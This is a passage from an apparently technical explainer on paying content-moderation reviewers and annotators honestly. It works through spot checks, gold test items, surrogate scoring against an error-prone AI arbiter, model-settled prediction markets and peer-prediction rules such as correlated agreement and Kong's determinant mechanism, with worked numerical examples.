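*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) shows how to use this effect. In its model, students earn a reward only if a teaching assistant checks their grade and gives the same one. Suppose that 80% of assignments are good, students and assistants each judge correctly 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of reading an assignment. A student who reported "good" without reading would match the assistant most of the time. If every assignment were equally likely to be checked, whatever grade the student reported, the assistant would have to check half of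 them to make reading worthwhile.

But the assistant can do much less work by checking the rarer grade more often. The formula from Zarkoob and colleagues gives a check rate of about 10% for reports of "good" and 29% for reports of "bad". Because only checked grades can earn anything, this makes "bad" more rewarding when correct and offsets the temptation to report "good" every time. With three students per assignment, the assistant has to grade only 18% of assignments. To keep the two rates separate, he sometimes has to ignore a grade he has already given. If he used it to check all three students, he would have to grade more assignments overall.

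A moderation platform has the same problem when violations are rare. If only 5% of ordinary posts violate the rules and the verdict is hidden, a reviewer would report her signal only if a correct answer of "violating" earned, on average, between 4.75 and 76 times as much as a correct answer of "fine".

The platform can also apply the four-to-one ratio for overrides through its check rates. It could check 5% of agreements and 20% of overrides, and pay the same bonus of just over $14.29 for each checked answer that is correct. Experts would then spend more of their time on disagreements, but copying would still be risky.

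If the platform wants to check disagreements more often without favouring them, it can adjust the bonuses to cancel the difference. For example, it could check 2% of agreements and 20% of disagreements, and pay ten times as much for a correct agreement as for a correct disagreement. Or it could base payments only on a random sample of all answers and use extra checks just to correct mistakes.

Under any of these schemes, the reviewer must not know, before she answers, which posts the platform will check. The expert who supplies the trusted answer also shouldn't see the verdict, because if the expert leaned toward it, the bonus would again reward the reviewer for agreeing with it. Honest mistakes by the expert do less damage. If the expert is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the bonus only has to rise from $13.79 to $15.33.

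### Test items with known answers

A spot check needs a new trusted answer for every post in the sample. A requester can reuse trusted answers by mixing *test items*, whose answers he already knows, into the ordinary work. Researchers also call these gold or golden questions.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study test items for preference annotation, in which people choose the better of two responses from a language model. They conclude that test items should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary items. If people are split evenly over a question, a wrong answer is weak evidence of carelessness. If test items look different, annotators can be careful on those and careless on the rest. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred test items, because annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

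Liu and colleagues chose test items using a reward model, a program that predicts which response people will prefer, and picked the pairs with the most confident predictions. On most of the six datasets, the most confident tenth of predictions matched the human labels more than 90% of the time. They then tested the items on 90 annotators recruited through the research platform Prolific. For comparison, some test items contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got all their test items right were more accurate on the other questions than those who missed any, and this gap was larger for the items chosen with the model than for the instruction items. The experiment supports using such items to identify careful annotators, but it doesn't show how much more careful a bonus would make them.

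If annotators can copy a program, choosing items this way might let them pass easily, because the model is most certain about pairs that similar programs would also tend to get right. Even randomly chosen test items can favour copying. Suppose the platform uses 40 ordinary posts as test items and pays a bonus for getting at least 34 right. A reviewer who copies the arbiter is right 90% of the time and has a 90% chance of passing. One who reports only what she sees is right 80% of the time and has a 29% chance.

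The platform can fix this by choosing test items so that the arbiter is right on exactly half of the violating posts and half of the fine ones. It could find the arbiter's mistakes in earlier spot checks or among decisions that users appealed successfully. With 40 of these items and a pass mark of 26, the honest reviewer would pass 99% of the time and the copier 4% of the time.

If her bonus depends only on test items and she can't tell which posts they are, such a set also removes any reason to use the verdict, because the verdict is no better than a coin toss on the posts that affect her pay. Her best answer is then her own signal. The platform can tell reviewers how it chose the items, because knowing this makes copying less attractive. But the set can include only the kinds of mistakes the platform has already found, so the platform still needs random spot checks to discover new ones.

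A single pass mark also gives uneven incentives. A reviewer who is sure to pass can reduce her effort until she is just above the mark, while one with no chance of passing may give up. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a pass-or-fail bonus with payment that rises steadily with measured quality. For each, it calculates how far the requester falls short of what he could achieve if he observed quality directly. With steady payment, this shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of checked answers, so four times as many checks reduce it to about a quarter. With a pass-or-fail bonus, going from 100 to 400 checks would reduce it only to about 44% of its original size. This favours paying a bonus for each correct test item over a single bonus for passing the whole test.

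Test items are harder to find where people can legitimately disagree. Liu and colleagues point out that a preference question may have no true answer, so an annotator who disagrees with an expert may just have different tastes. They propose judging annotators by their self-consistency instead. This can expose people who answer at random, but anyone who copied a program that always gives the same answer to the same question would be perfectly consistent.

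## Paying against the verdict after correcting for its errors

Spot checks and test items need trusted answers from experts. The arbiter supplies a verdict on every post at almost no cost, but paying reviewers simply for matching it leads them to answer "fine" in the blind spot. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2022) shows that a requester can still base payments on a flawed verdict if he knows how often it is wrong. He adjusts the payment for each verdict so that the arbiter's errors cancel out on average.

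### The corrected payment

The correction uses two error rates. The miss rate m is the share of violating posts that the arbiter passes, and the false-flag rate f is the share of fine posts that it flags. The requester also needs a rule for paying when he knows the truth. Under that rule, a given report would earn V if the post were violating and N if it were not. He then pays:

- if the verdict is "violating": [(1 − f)V − mN] / (1 − m − f)
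- if the verdict is "fine": [(1 − m)N − fV] / (1 − m − f)

If the post is violating, the arbiter flags it with probability 1 − m and passes it with probability m. Leaving out the shared denominator, the average payment is

(1 − m)[(1 − f)V − mN] + m[(1 − m)N − fV] = (1 − m − f)V

The terms in N cancel, and dividing by the denominator leaves V. If the post is fine, the average is

f[(1 − f)V − mN] + (1 − f)[(1 − m)N − fV] = (1 − m − f)N

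and dividing leaves N. So a report earns on average exactly what it would have earned against the truth, and if the original rule rewards honesty, the corrected one does too.

On blind-spot posts, m is 0.6 and f is 0.05. If a correct label is worth one point and a wrong one nothing, the corrected payments are these:

| Report | Verdict "violating" | Verdict "fine" | Average if she sees a violation | Average if she doesn't |
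|---|---|---|---|---|
| violating | 2.71 | −0.14 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| fine | −1.71 | 1.14 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

When the reviewer sees a violation, there is a 33% chance that the arbiter will flag the post. Reporting "violating" therefore earns her 0.33 × 2.71 − 0.67 × 0.14 = 0.80 points on average, and reporting "fine" earns her 0.20. She now answers "violating" if she puts the chance of a flag above 22.5%, which is how often the arbiter flags blind-spot posts in general, whereas under the plain matching payment she would do so only if she put it above 50%.

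The same correction works for probabilities. Under the quadratic rule, stating 80% earns 1.99 points if the arbiter flags the post and 0.27 if it doesn't. The average is 0.84, the same as if the answer were scored against the truth.

The correction also keeps any faults of the original rule. For example, if only 5% of posts are violating and each correct label earns one point, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time does best to answer "fine" every time, even if the platform knows the truth and pays by it. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, an earlier version of the work, suggest dividing the payment for a correct label by that label's frequency. A correct "violating" would then earn 20 points and a correct "fine" about 1.05, a ratio of 19 to 1. Any ratio between 4.75 and 76 makes it best for this reviewer to report what she sees.

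### Large gains, fines and limits on fines

The correction is exact only on average, and single payments can be far from what the reviewer deserves. If she correctly labels a fine post "fine" and the arbiter wrongly flags it, she loses 1.71 points. Liu, Wang and Chen show that the gap between the payments for the two verdicts is (V − N) / (1 − m − f), so it widens as the arbiter gets worse. If the arbiter caught only 10% of violations and had the same false-flag rate, payments would range from −18 to 19 points. Liu, Wang and Chen recommend paying nothing when 1 − m − f is close to zero.

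In the blind spot, an honest reviewer's payment has a standard deviation of about 1.15 points per post, compared with 0.4 if the platform knew the truth. The platform would therefore need about eight times as many posts to measure her accuracy equally well.

Paying against the corrected verdict still gives a rater steadier income than rare spot checks. Examining a post raises her average score from 0.5 to 0.8, so if it costs her 10 cents, the platform must pay more than 33 cents per point. At that rate, she would earn about $27 over 100 posts, with a standard deviation of about $4. Checking 5% of her answers, with the verdict hidden, would give her the same average income but a standard deviation of $13.

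At 33 cents per point, her largest loss on one post is 57 cents. The platform could add a fixed fee of 57 cents to every payment so that none is negative. This wouldn't change her incentives, but it would raise the average cost per post from 27 cents to 84. Deducting losses from gains over a batch is much cheaper, because an honest reviewer's total for 100 posts would almost never be negative.

Replacing negative payments with zero does change the incentives. When the reviewer sees a violation, reporting "violating" would earn her 0.90 points on average and reporting "fine" would earn 0.77, so honesty would earn her only 0.13 points more, down from 0.60. She would now report a violation only if she were more than 70% sure of one, so if she thought it 65% likely, she would call the post fine. Under the quadratic rule, the same change would lead the reviewer in the running example to state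 100% or 0% instead of 80% or 20%.

### Using the wrong error rates

A platform that hasn't noticed the blind spot would apply the error rates for ordinary posts, 0.1 and 0.1, to every post. A reviewer would then earn 1.125 points for matching the verdict and lose 0.125 for not matching it. These amounts are the same for both labels, so the correction only rescales the payment for agreement. On a blind-spot post where the reviewer sees a violation, reporting "fine" earns an average of 0.71 points and reporting "violating" earns 0.29.

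Averaging the error rates over all posts hardly helps. With one post in ten in the blind spot, the overall rates are 0.15 and 0.095, and "fine" still earns 0.69 on a blind-spot post, against 0.31 for the honest answer. Under these rates, a reviewer who can't tell the classes apart would do best to be honest, because the errors cancel across the posts she might be looking at, but one who recognises the blind spot would earn more by answering "fine" there. The proof by Liu and colleagues assumes tasks are alike beforehand, so the platform needs separate rates for any types of post reviewers can distinguish.

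The estimates of those rates don't have to be very precise for honest labels to pay more. If the false-flag rate is right, the reviewer's honest label pays more in the blind spot as long as the estimated miss rate is between 39% and 81%. But an error within that range still distorts how much she earns, which matters if the platform uses the scores to compare reviewers.

### Showing the verdict first

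The correction fails if the reviewer sees the verdict before answering. If she sees "violating", she earns 2.71 points by repeating it and loses 1.71 by answering "fine". If she sees "fine", she earns 1.14 by repeating it and loses 0.14 by answering "violating". Copying every verdict in the blind spot earns her an average of 1.50 points per post, almost twice the 0.80 she would earn by answering honestly. Liu and Chen note that no scoring rule avoids this, because once someone knows the answer that will determine her payment, reporting it always pays best.

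The proof requires the verdict and the reviewer's signal to be independent given the truth, and hiding the verdict doesn't guarantee this. She may have access to a similar program. Even without one, the same posts may mislead both her and the arbiter, and then her score overstates her accuracy. In the extreme case, the arbiter would flag only posts on which she also sees a violation. With the same error rates as before, she would average 1.14 points, which corresponds to an impossible accuracy of 114%.

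### Estimating the error rates

The most direct way to estimate the rates is to have experts judge a random sample of posts of each type. For the blind spot, with a sample of 25 violating posts, the estimated miss rate would fall between 39% and 81% about 98% of the time. The platform can then use the estimate on thousands of posts, whereas a spot check applies to only one. The platform would have to estimate the rates again whenever it changed the arbiter or people began posting different material.

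Liu and colleagues give a method that needs no trusted answers. They don't start with an arbiter at all, but use another reviewer's report as the noisy stand-in for the truth. At least three people judge each item, and the requester counts how often one, two or three randomly chosen reports are all "violating". Let s be the share of posts that are violating, c the share of violations that reviewers catch, and w the share of fine posts that they wrongly flag. If their errors are independent, then:

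- one report is "violating" with frequency sc + (1 − s)w
- two reports are both "violating" with frequency sc² + (1 − s)w²
- three reports are all "violating" with frequency sc³ + (1 − s)w³

In the running example, these frequencies are 50%, 34% and 26%. Solving the equations gives c + w = 1 and cw = 0.16, so the two rates are 80% and 20%. The requester can't tell from the counts alone which is which, because reviewers who reversed all their answers could produce the same counts. To tell them apart, the paper assumes that one label is more common and that the requester knows which. In the example the labels are equally common, so he would have to assume instead that reviewers are usually right.

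A requester with an arbiter can take one more step. In the blind spot, it flags 33% of posts that reviewers label "violating" and 12% of those they label "fine". He now knows how accurate the reviewers are, so he can write two more equations:

0.8(1 − m) + 0.2f = 0.33 and 0.2(1 − m) + 0.8f = 0.12

Their solution is m = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the arbiter's true error rates in the blind spot. But if the reviewers all copied their answers from one program, they would agree perfectly and appear to make no mistakes. The arbiter's estimated error rates would then measure only how often it differed from that program.

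Liu and colleagues tested their method on 14 sets of human forecasts and answers for which they knew the truth. On nine of them, the correlation between people's corrected and true scores was above 0.8. The corrected scores understated people's errors by about 20%, as we would expect if people tended to make the same mistakes. Only 40% of the forecasters whom the method placed in the top 10% were also in the top 10% under the quadratic rule. The method also did less well with only four or five answers per question. The people in all 14 sets had given their answers under other arrangements, so the test shows how well the scores measure accuracy, but not whether paying people according to the scores makes them honest.

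*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that collected people's confidence in scientific claims and used the rules to apply surrogate scores to questions that nobody would resolve. The paper says that the remaining challenge is to find a stand-in with known error rates, and that without the truth it can't claim much about whether it found the best experts.

### Scoring against another forecast

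The stand-in for the truth can also be a probability. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replace the outcome in the quadratic rule with a *proxy*, which is another estimate of the same probability:

score = 1 − (q − proxy)²

The forecaster doesn't know the proxy when she states q, so her best choice is to state its expected value. The rule is provably strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true probability. Individual proxies can be far from that probability without removing her incentive to report honestly.

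An accurate forecast isn't necessarily an unbiased proxy in this sense. In the blind spot, the arbiter's forecasts of 38.7% after the verdict "fine" and 88.9% after "violating" are as accurate as the verdict allows. But a reviewer who sees a violation expects the forecast to average 0.33 × 88.9% + 0.67 × 38.7%, or about 55%, so she would state 55% when she believes 80%. The forecast is too close to the 50% starting point because it doesn't include what she saw.

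The table shows what she would state in the blind spot if the platform paid her by the quadratic rule, scoring her answer against different stand-ins for the truth. Each stand-in is hidden until she answers.

| Stand-in for the truth | States if she sees a violation | States if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict, uncorrected | 33% | 12% |
| The verdict, corrected with ordinary error rates | 29% | 3% |
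| The arbiter's forecast given its verdict | 55% | 45% |
| The verdict, corrected with blind-spot error rates | 80% | 20% |

Witkowski and colleagues build their proxy from the forecasters' own answers by taking the average forecast and moving it further from 50%, so an average of 70%, for example, becomes 84%. They tested it on 5,728 forecasts by 426 people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Scores based on this proxy predicted who would be accurate on other questions almost as well as scores based on real outcomes, and they describe the proxy as competitive when there are few questions.

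They concede that any such proxy will be slightly biased in practice, but argue that forecasters could exploit the bias only if they knew it, which is perhaps unlikely. This is less reassuring for a platform whose reviewers see the arbiter's mistakes every day, since they could learn the bias.

### Markets settled by a language model

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price can serve as an estimate of the event's probability. Somebody has to decide whether the event happened. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* proposes giving this job to a language model. Its author is the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, and its publisher invests in cryptocurrency companies. The article argues for the idea but reports no market that has settled this way.

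The contract's creator would choose a specific model version and write the exact prompt it would receive. A blockchain, a shared public record that is hard to alter, would store both before trading began. When the contract ended, the model would read the permitted sources, and its answer would determine who got paid.

Hall bases his case on failures of the present arrangements. In one market on the end of a US government shutdown, the rules used the date shown on a government website. The president signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website didn't change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost. In another, someone allegedly edited the online map that was to settle a contract about territory in Ukraine. A fixed model has no money at stake and would be harder to bribe than a committee. Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes and that people could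 plant false stories in its sources, and he recommends trying it on low-stakes contracts first.

His answer to the model's mistakes is that traders can allow for them: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." Predictability may be enough to make a bet fair, since both sides know what they are betting on, but it isn't enough to make the price a good estimate of the truth. Suppose the arbiter settles a contract on whether a blind-spot post is violating. The contract is worth 33 cents to the reviewer who sees a violation, so she would sell at 80 cents, even though that price matches her honest estimate of the truth. a16z crypto makes the same complaint about existing markets, where prices mix the chance of the event with guesses about the settlement ruling.

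If the requester knew the error rates, he could correct the price by subtracting the false-flag rate f and dividing by 1 − m − f. This turns 33% back into (0.33 − 0.05) / 0.35 = 80%. But he can't estimate those rates for a disputed election, because it doesn't belong to a large class of similar cases.

Publishing the model and prompt also creates a problem for questions about existing material, such as whether a post breaks a rule. Traders who can run the model themselves can learn the verdict before trading, so the price will move to almost $0 or $1 whatever they think of the post. For questions about future events, traders can't learn the verdict this way until the model's sources exist.

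### Markets that settle on a later forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that needs neither the truth nor an arbiter. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed small probability. The last forecast then stands in for the truth. The final few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns

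r × log(q / previous q) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q) / (1 − previous q))

where q is her forecast and r is the last one. This is the payment for improvement from Hanson's market scoring rule, with a logarithmic score and the last forecast in place of the outcome. If a reviewer moves the forecast from 50% to 80% and the last forecast is 99%, she gains 0.46 points. If the last forecast is 1%, she loses 0.90.

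The last forecaster is a better stand-in than an ordinary colleague because she has seen everyone's forecasts. If an early forecaster is honest and later ones believe her, the early forecaster expects the last forecast to equal her own on average. She may still be tempted to exaggerate, because this can make later forecasters more certain, and close agreement on a near-certain answer pays more. Each later forecaster with independent information reduces her influence on the last forecast. If there are enough of them between her and the last forecaster, and the others are honest, honesty pays her the most.

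By the paper's formula, six later forecasts are enough when reviewers are right 80% of the time. A platform that also wants an average of 20 reviewers it can pay according to their forecasts would close the market with probability 1/26 after each forecast. An average of 26 people would then judge each post, which is far too many for routine moderation but might suit an important policy question. A requester who trusts a few experts can instead place them at the end.

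Everyone could also repeat the starting forecast, but then all payments would be zero because nobody would have improved on it. A more serious danger is that later forecasters all consult the same program. The last forecast would then follow that program, and an early reviewer would earn the most by predicting the program's output. Srinivasan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that signals are independent given the truth. They also assume that everyone starts from the same prior and is indifferent to risk. They call empirical tests the most important next step.

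A market that settles on its own closing price has a weaker basis. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, calls such a market a bubble, because its contracts are worth only what later traders will pay. It describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which the organisers settled on final prices when the replications took too long. The market correctly predicted 75% of the replications, but the review points out that this doesn't support settling on prices, because the traders had expected the replications to decide their payments.

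In *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (Della Penna, 2024), people report in ordinary language, and a language model determines both the outcome and the payments. If the truth will eventually come out, people earn more when the model's forecast has a smaller error. Otherwise, they earn more when the model rates their reports as more consistent. For a case in the blind spot, a reviewer could explain that a harmless-looking word is a new slur, which she can't do with a label or a price.

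Della Penna's example has two statements, each equally likely to be true or false. Three people have a clue about the first statement and three about the second, and each clue is right two-thirds of the time. The question is whether exactly one of the statements is true. No single clue moves the probability from 50%, so nobody has a reason to trade in an ordinary market, but a model that read all six reports could combine them. Even the best use of all six clues gives the right answer only about 62% of the time, though Della Penna writes that together they settle the question with high probability.

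The proof that honesty pays requires the model to choose nearly the best outcome from honest reports. If the truth never becomes known, the model must also be able to detect any false report by comparing it with the others. In the example, two honest people with clues about the same fact disagree 44% of the time, so disagreement is poor evidence of a lie. Paying for consistency could also reward six people for agreeing on an invented story. Where the model has a blind spot, it may wrongly treat the one reviewer who recognises the slur as the inconsistent one.

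## Paying people by comparison with one another

Most of the payment methods so far need information besides the reviewers' answers, such as expert judgments, test items or a verdict with known error rates. Peer prediction uses only what two or more reviewers report about the same posts, so the arbiter's blind spot doesn't affect anyone's pay as long as the reviewers don't get their answers from the arbiter.

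The simplest version pays two reviewers a fixed amount whenever their labels match. This works in the running example. A reviewer who sees a violation expects an honest peer to report one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the honest label is more likely to match.

Paying reviewers for matching a peer fails when violations are rare. Suppose 100 posts in 1,000 are violating. A reviewer sees a violation in 80 of those and, mistakenly, in 180 of the 900 fine posts. Her peer, who has the same error rates, reports a violation on 64 of the 80 and 36 of the 180, or 38% of the 260 posts. She is therefore more likely to match by answering "fine", even though she saw a violation and her peer is honest. If both reviewers reason this way, they answer "fine" to everything and match every time, and the platform learns nothing about the posts.

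Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If she were rewarded for agreeing with the next buyer, she wouldn't report her bad experience.

### Scoring the forecast behind a report

Miller and colleagues solve this by treating each report as a forecast of the next one. Their method, which gave peer prediction its name, has three steps:

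1. The requester calculates how likely a peer is to report "violating" after each report the reviewer could make.
2. The reviewer reports only her label.
3. The requester looks up the forecast for that label and scores it against the peer's actual report with a proper scoring rule.

If 10% of posts are violating, the label "violating" stands for a 38% forecast that the reviewer's peer will also report "violating", and "fine" stands for a 22% forecast. When the reviewer sees a violation, she believes the 38% forecast. Under the quadratic rule, she then expects 0.763 points for answering "violating" and 0.735 for answering "fine". When she sees no violation, she expects 0.831 for "fine" and 0.802 for "violating". She doesn't have to calculate any of this, but she must trust the requester to do the calculations correctly.

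To make the calculation, the requester needs only rough estimates of how common violations are and how often reviewers err. If he assumes that 10% of posts are violating, honest labels pay best as long as the true share is between about 5% and 45%. But if the true share is 2% and the reviewer knows this, she expects her peer to report a violation only 25% of the time when she sees one. That is closer to the 22% forecast for a "fine" label than to the 38% forecast for a "violation" label, so she answers "fine" whatever she sees.

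Written reviews seem harder to score, because nobody could list the probability of every possible text. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, uses a language model to estimate the probabilities it needs. Its rule pays a reviewer more if her text helps the model predict what another reviewer wrote about the same item. The rule was tested on reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Average scores fell when a GPT-4 review replaced a human one, and fell further with GPT-3.5. The scores can therefore separate reviews of different quality on average, but the reviewers in this test were not writing to earn those scores.

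### Agreements that carry no information

Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that each reviewer does best by being honest if the others are. But the same payment scheme can also have *uninformative equilibria*, in which people's reports don't depend on what they see.

If the reviewer's peer always answers "fine", the reviewer earns 0.95 points under the quadratic rule above by answering "fine" and 0.85 by answering "violating", so she also does best to answer "fine" every time. Both reviewers earn more this way than the 0.81 they would average by being honest, and neither has to read the posts.

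A better scoring rule can't remove this problem. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings about two people giving yes-or-no reports on one item. In that setting, any payment rule that uses only the two reports and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. Shnayder and colleagues point out that such a scheme could lead people to misreport when they would have been honest without it. Experiments are needed to show whether real people find these equilibria. In theory, asking each reviewer a second question or comparing her answers on several posts can make the equilibria less attractive.

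### Asking what other people will say

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks a second question. Many people judge the same item. Each gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. A person who answers k receives

score = log(x(k) / ȳ(k)) + α × Σ x(j) × log(y(j) / x(j))

- x(k) is the share of people who gave answer k.
- ȳ(k) is the average of everyone's predictions of that share. It is a geometric mean, so the rule averages the logarithms of the predictions.
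- y(j) is her own prediction for answer j. The sum runs over all possible answers.
- α is a positive weight that the requester chooses.

The first part pays her for giving an answer that turns out more common than the group predicted. The second part is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise.

The first part rewards honesty because people treat their own signal as evidence about everyone else's. If 10% of posts are violating, a reviewer who sees a violation predicts that 38% of the group will report one, while a reviewer who sees none predicts 22%. In a large group of honest reviewers, the first part of the score is then:

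| Post | Share answering "violating" | Average prediction of that share | Score for "violating" | Score for "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| violating | 80% | 34% | 0.85 | −1.17 |
| fine | 20% | 24% | −0.19 | 0.07 |

A reviewer who sees a violation thinks there is only a 31% chance that it is real. She still expects to gain 0.13 points by answering "violating" and to lose 0.31 by answering "fine", because the gain is large when she is right. A reviewer who sees no violation expects to gain 0.04 points by answering "fine" and to lose 0.17 by answering "violating".

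The requester doesn't need to know how common violations are or how accurate reviewers are, although the reviewers must share the same starting beliefs. If he sets α to 1, the scores also sum to zero, so he knows the total cost in advance. Kong (2019) says in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* that the original theory requires infinitely many participants. Later versions work with small groups but still ask people for predictions. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that organisations will adopt such rules, because forms for reporting beliefs are cumbersome and people reason badly about probabilities.

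The predictions can also help the requester choose an answer when most people are wrong. Lu and colleagues give the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a big, famous city. People who know it isn't can still predict that most others will say yes, so "no" turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

### Subtracting agreement across different posts

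Moderators label hundreds of posts, so a platform can learn how often two reviewers would match without having looked at the same thing. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a rule based on this idea in 2013. As Shnayder and colleagues describe it, the requester makes two comparisons:

1. He picks a post that both reviewers labelled and adds one point if their labels match.
2. He takes the reviewer's label on a second post and her peer's label on a third, and subtracts one point if those match.

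The reviewers don't know which posts he will use for which comparison. Two honest reviewers in the running example match on the same post 68% of the time and across different posts 50% of the time, so each earns an average of

0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18

If either reviewer always answers "fine" or guesses at random, the two match equally often in both comparisons and the average is zero. Examining the posts therefore adds 0.18 points per post. If a reviewer values the effort of examining a post at 10 cents, the platform must pay more than about 56 cents per point to make it worthwhile.

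The subtraction also fixes the problem with rare violations. When 10% of posts are violating, a reviewer who sees a violation expects her peer to label that post "violating" 38% of the time. She expects him to give that label to some other post only 26% of the time, his overall rate. Reporting "violating" therefore earns her 0.12 points on average, and reporting "fine" loses her 0.12. Over all posts, though, two honest reviewers average only 0.065 points, so the platform would have to pay more than $1.54 per point.

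The rule is *strongly truthful* for yes-or-no questions if the reviewers' signals are positively correlated. This means two reviewers earn more by both being honest than with any other pair of strategies, with one exception. They would earn the same if both called every violation "fine" and every fine post "violating", because their answers would match just as often. They would gain nothing by arranging this, and the requester could expose it with a few trusted answers.

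### When there are more than two answers

Suppose the platform now asks reviewers to choose between "fine", "mild" and "severe". In every 100 pairs of honest labels on the same post, 40 are both "fine", 11 are both "mild" and 11 are both "severe". Another 18 have one "mild" and one "severe", 10 have one "fine" and one "mild", and 10 have one "fine" and one "severe".

The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule pays two honest reviewers an average of 0.245 points here. If they both say "mild" for every violation, the 18 near misses become matches and their average rises to 0.30, so they earn more by hiding how serious the violations are.

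Shnayder and colleagues replace the rule with *correlated agreement*, which changes what counts as a match. For each pair of answers i and j, the requester needs the sign of

Δ(i, j) = P(i and j on the same post) − P(i) × P(j)

The second term is how often the pair would occur if the two labels came from different posts. In the example, the differences are:

| | fine | mild | severe |
|---|---|---|---|
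| fine | 0.15 | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| mild | −0.075 | 0.0475 | 0.0275 |
| severe | −0.075 | 0.0275 | 0.0475 |

The requester treats every pair with a positive difference as a match, so "mild" and "severe" now match each other. He then adds and subtracts points as before. Honest reviewers earn the sum of the positive entries, which is 0.30. No other strategies can earn more, because the highest possible score includes every positive entry and no negative ones. With two positively correlated answers, correlated agreement is the same as the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule.

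The rule has a weaker guarantee, which Shnayder and colleagues call *informed truthfulness*. No pair of strategies pays more than honesty, and any pair in which someone answers without looking pays strictly less. But other strategies that use the reviewers' signals may pay the same as honesty. In the example, a reviewer loses nothing by calling every violation "mild", because the rule counts "mild" and "severe" as matching the same answers. She therefore has a reason to look for violations but not to report their severity. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can do better if the requester knows only the signs.

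They checked how often these problems arise in 325,523 peer grades from online courses, covering 104 questions. The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule would have been strongly truthful on about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and on none with more. Neighbouring grades were usually positively correlated, as "mild" and "severe" are here. On roughly half of the questions, no two grades had the same pattern of signs, so correlated agreement would have given students a reason to distinguish between all the grades. The students hadn't been paid under either rule, and the calculation assumes that they graded roughly honestly.

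A requester who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the reports. He splits the posts into two halves and uses the signs estimated from each half to score the other, so no label affects the rule that scores it. Honesty is then only approximately the best strategy. The number of posts the proof requires grows with the cube of the number of possible answers.

### Kong's determinant rule

Kong's rule needs no estimate of the signs and only a few posts. For yes-or-no labels, the requester divides the posts that both reviewers labelled into two batches. In each batch he counts the four combinations of labels and calculates

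(both "violating") × (both "fine") − (only she says "violating") × (only her peer says "violating")

This number is the *determinant* of the two-by-two table of counts. He multiplies the determinants of the two batches to get her score.

Suppose each batch has ten posts. In the first, both reviewers say "violating" on four posts and "fine" on three. She alone says "violating" on two, and he alone says it on one. The determinant is 4 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 10. If the counts in the second batch are 3, 5, 1 and 1, in the same order, its determinant is 3 × 5 − 1 × 1 = 14 and her score is 10 × 14 = 140. If she had answered "fine" to everything, one number in each product would be zero, so her score would be zero.

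Multiplying the determinants from two batches also means the requester needn't know whether the reviewers tend to agree or disagree. In Kong's example, the two people usually give opposite answers, so the determinants are −6 and −4, but their product is a positive score of 24.

The rule is *dominantly truthful*, which means that honesty earns a reviewer at least as much on average as any other strategy, whatever her peers do. It also means that if she believes at least one peer with related signals is honest, honesty earns strictly more than any other strategy except swapping the labels. This is because misreporting multiplies the expected determinant by a factor between −1 and 1 that doesn't depend on the peer's behaviour. The definition needs the second condition because paying everyone the same amount would satisfy the first, as *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with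 a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) points out.

Earlier rules with this property needed infinitely many items. Kong's rule needs twice as many items as there are possible answers, so four posts are enough for yes-or-no labels. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one report tells about another, would also reward honesty. But no fixed number of items gives an unbiased estimate of it, while a fixed number is enough for the square of the determinant.

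Four posts are a poor basis for pay, even if they satisfy the theorem. In the running example, two honest reviewers would score zero 92% of the time, one point 5.6% of the time and minus one point 2.4% of the time. To cover 40 cents of effort, the platform would have to make each point worth more than $12.35.

Partial effort also earns little. If the reviewer examines half of the posts and guesses on the rest, the expected determinant in each batch halves, so her average score falls to a quarter of what full effort earns, compared with half under correlated agreement. A reviewer who can't examine every post therefore has less reason to examine any. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* notes that Kong later developed a wider family of such rules, partly to improve the incentive for effort.

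The table compares the rules for yes-or-no labels when 10% of posts are violating. The scales differ between rows, so only the two payments within a row can be compared.

| Rule | What the requester must know | Average if everyone is honest | Average if everyone always says "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | nothing | 0.68 | 1 |
| Scored forecast | how common violations are and how accurate reviewers are | 0.81 | 0.95 |
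| Bayesian truth serum, first part | nothing, but many people must judge each post | 0.06 | 0 |
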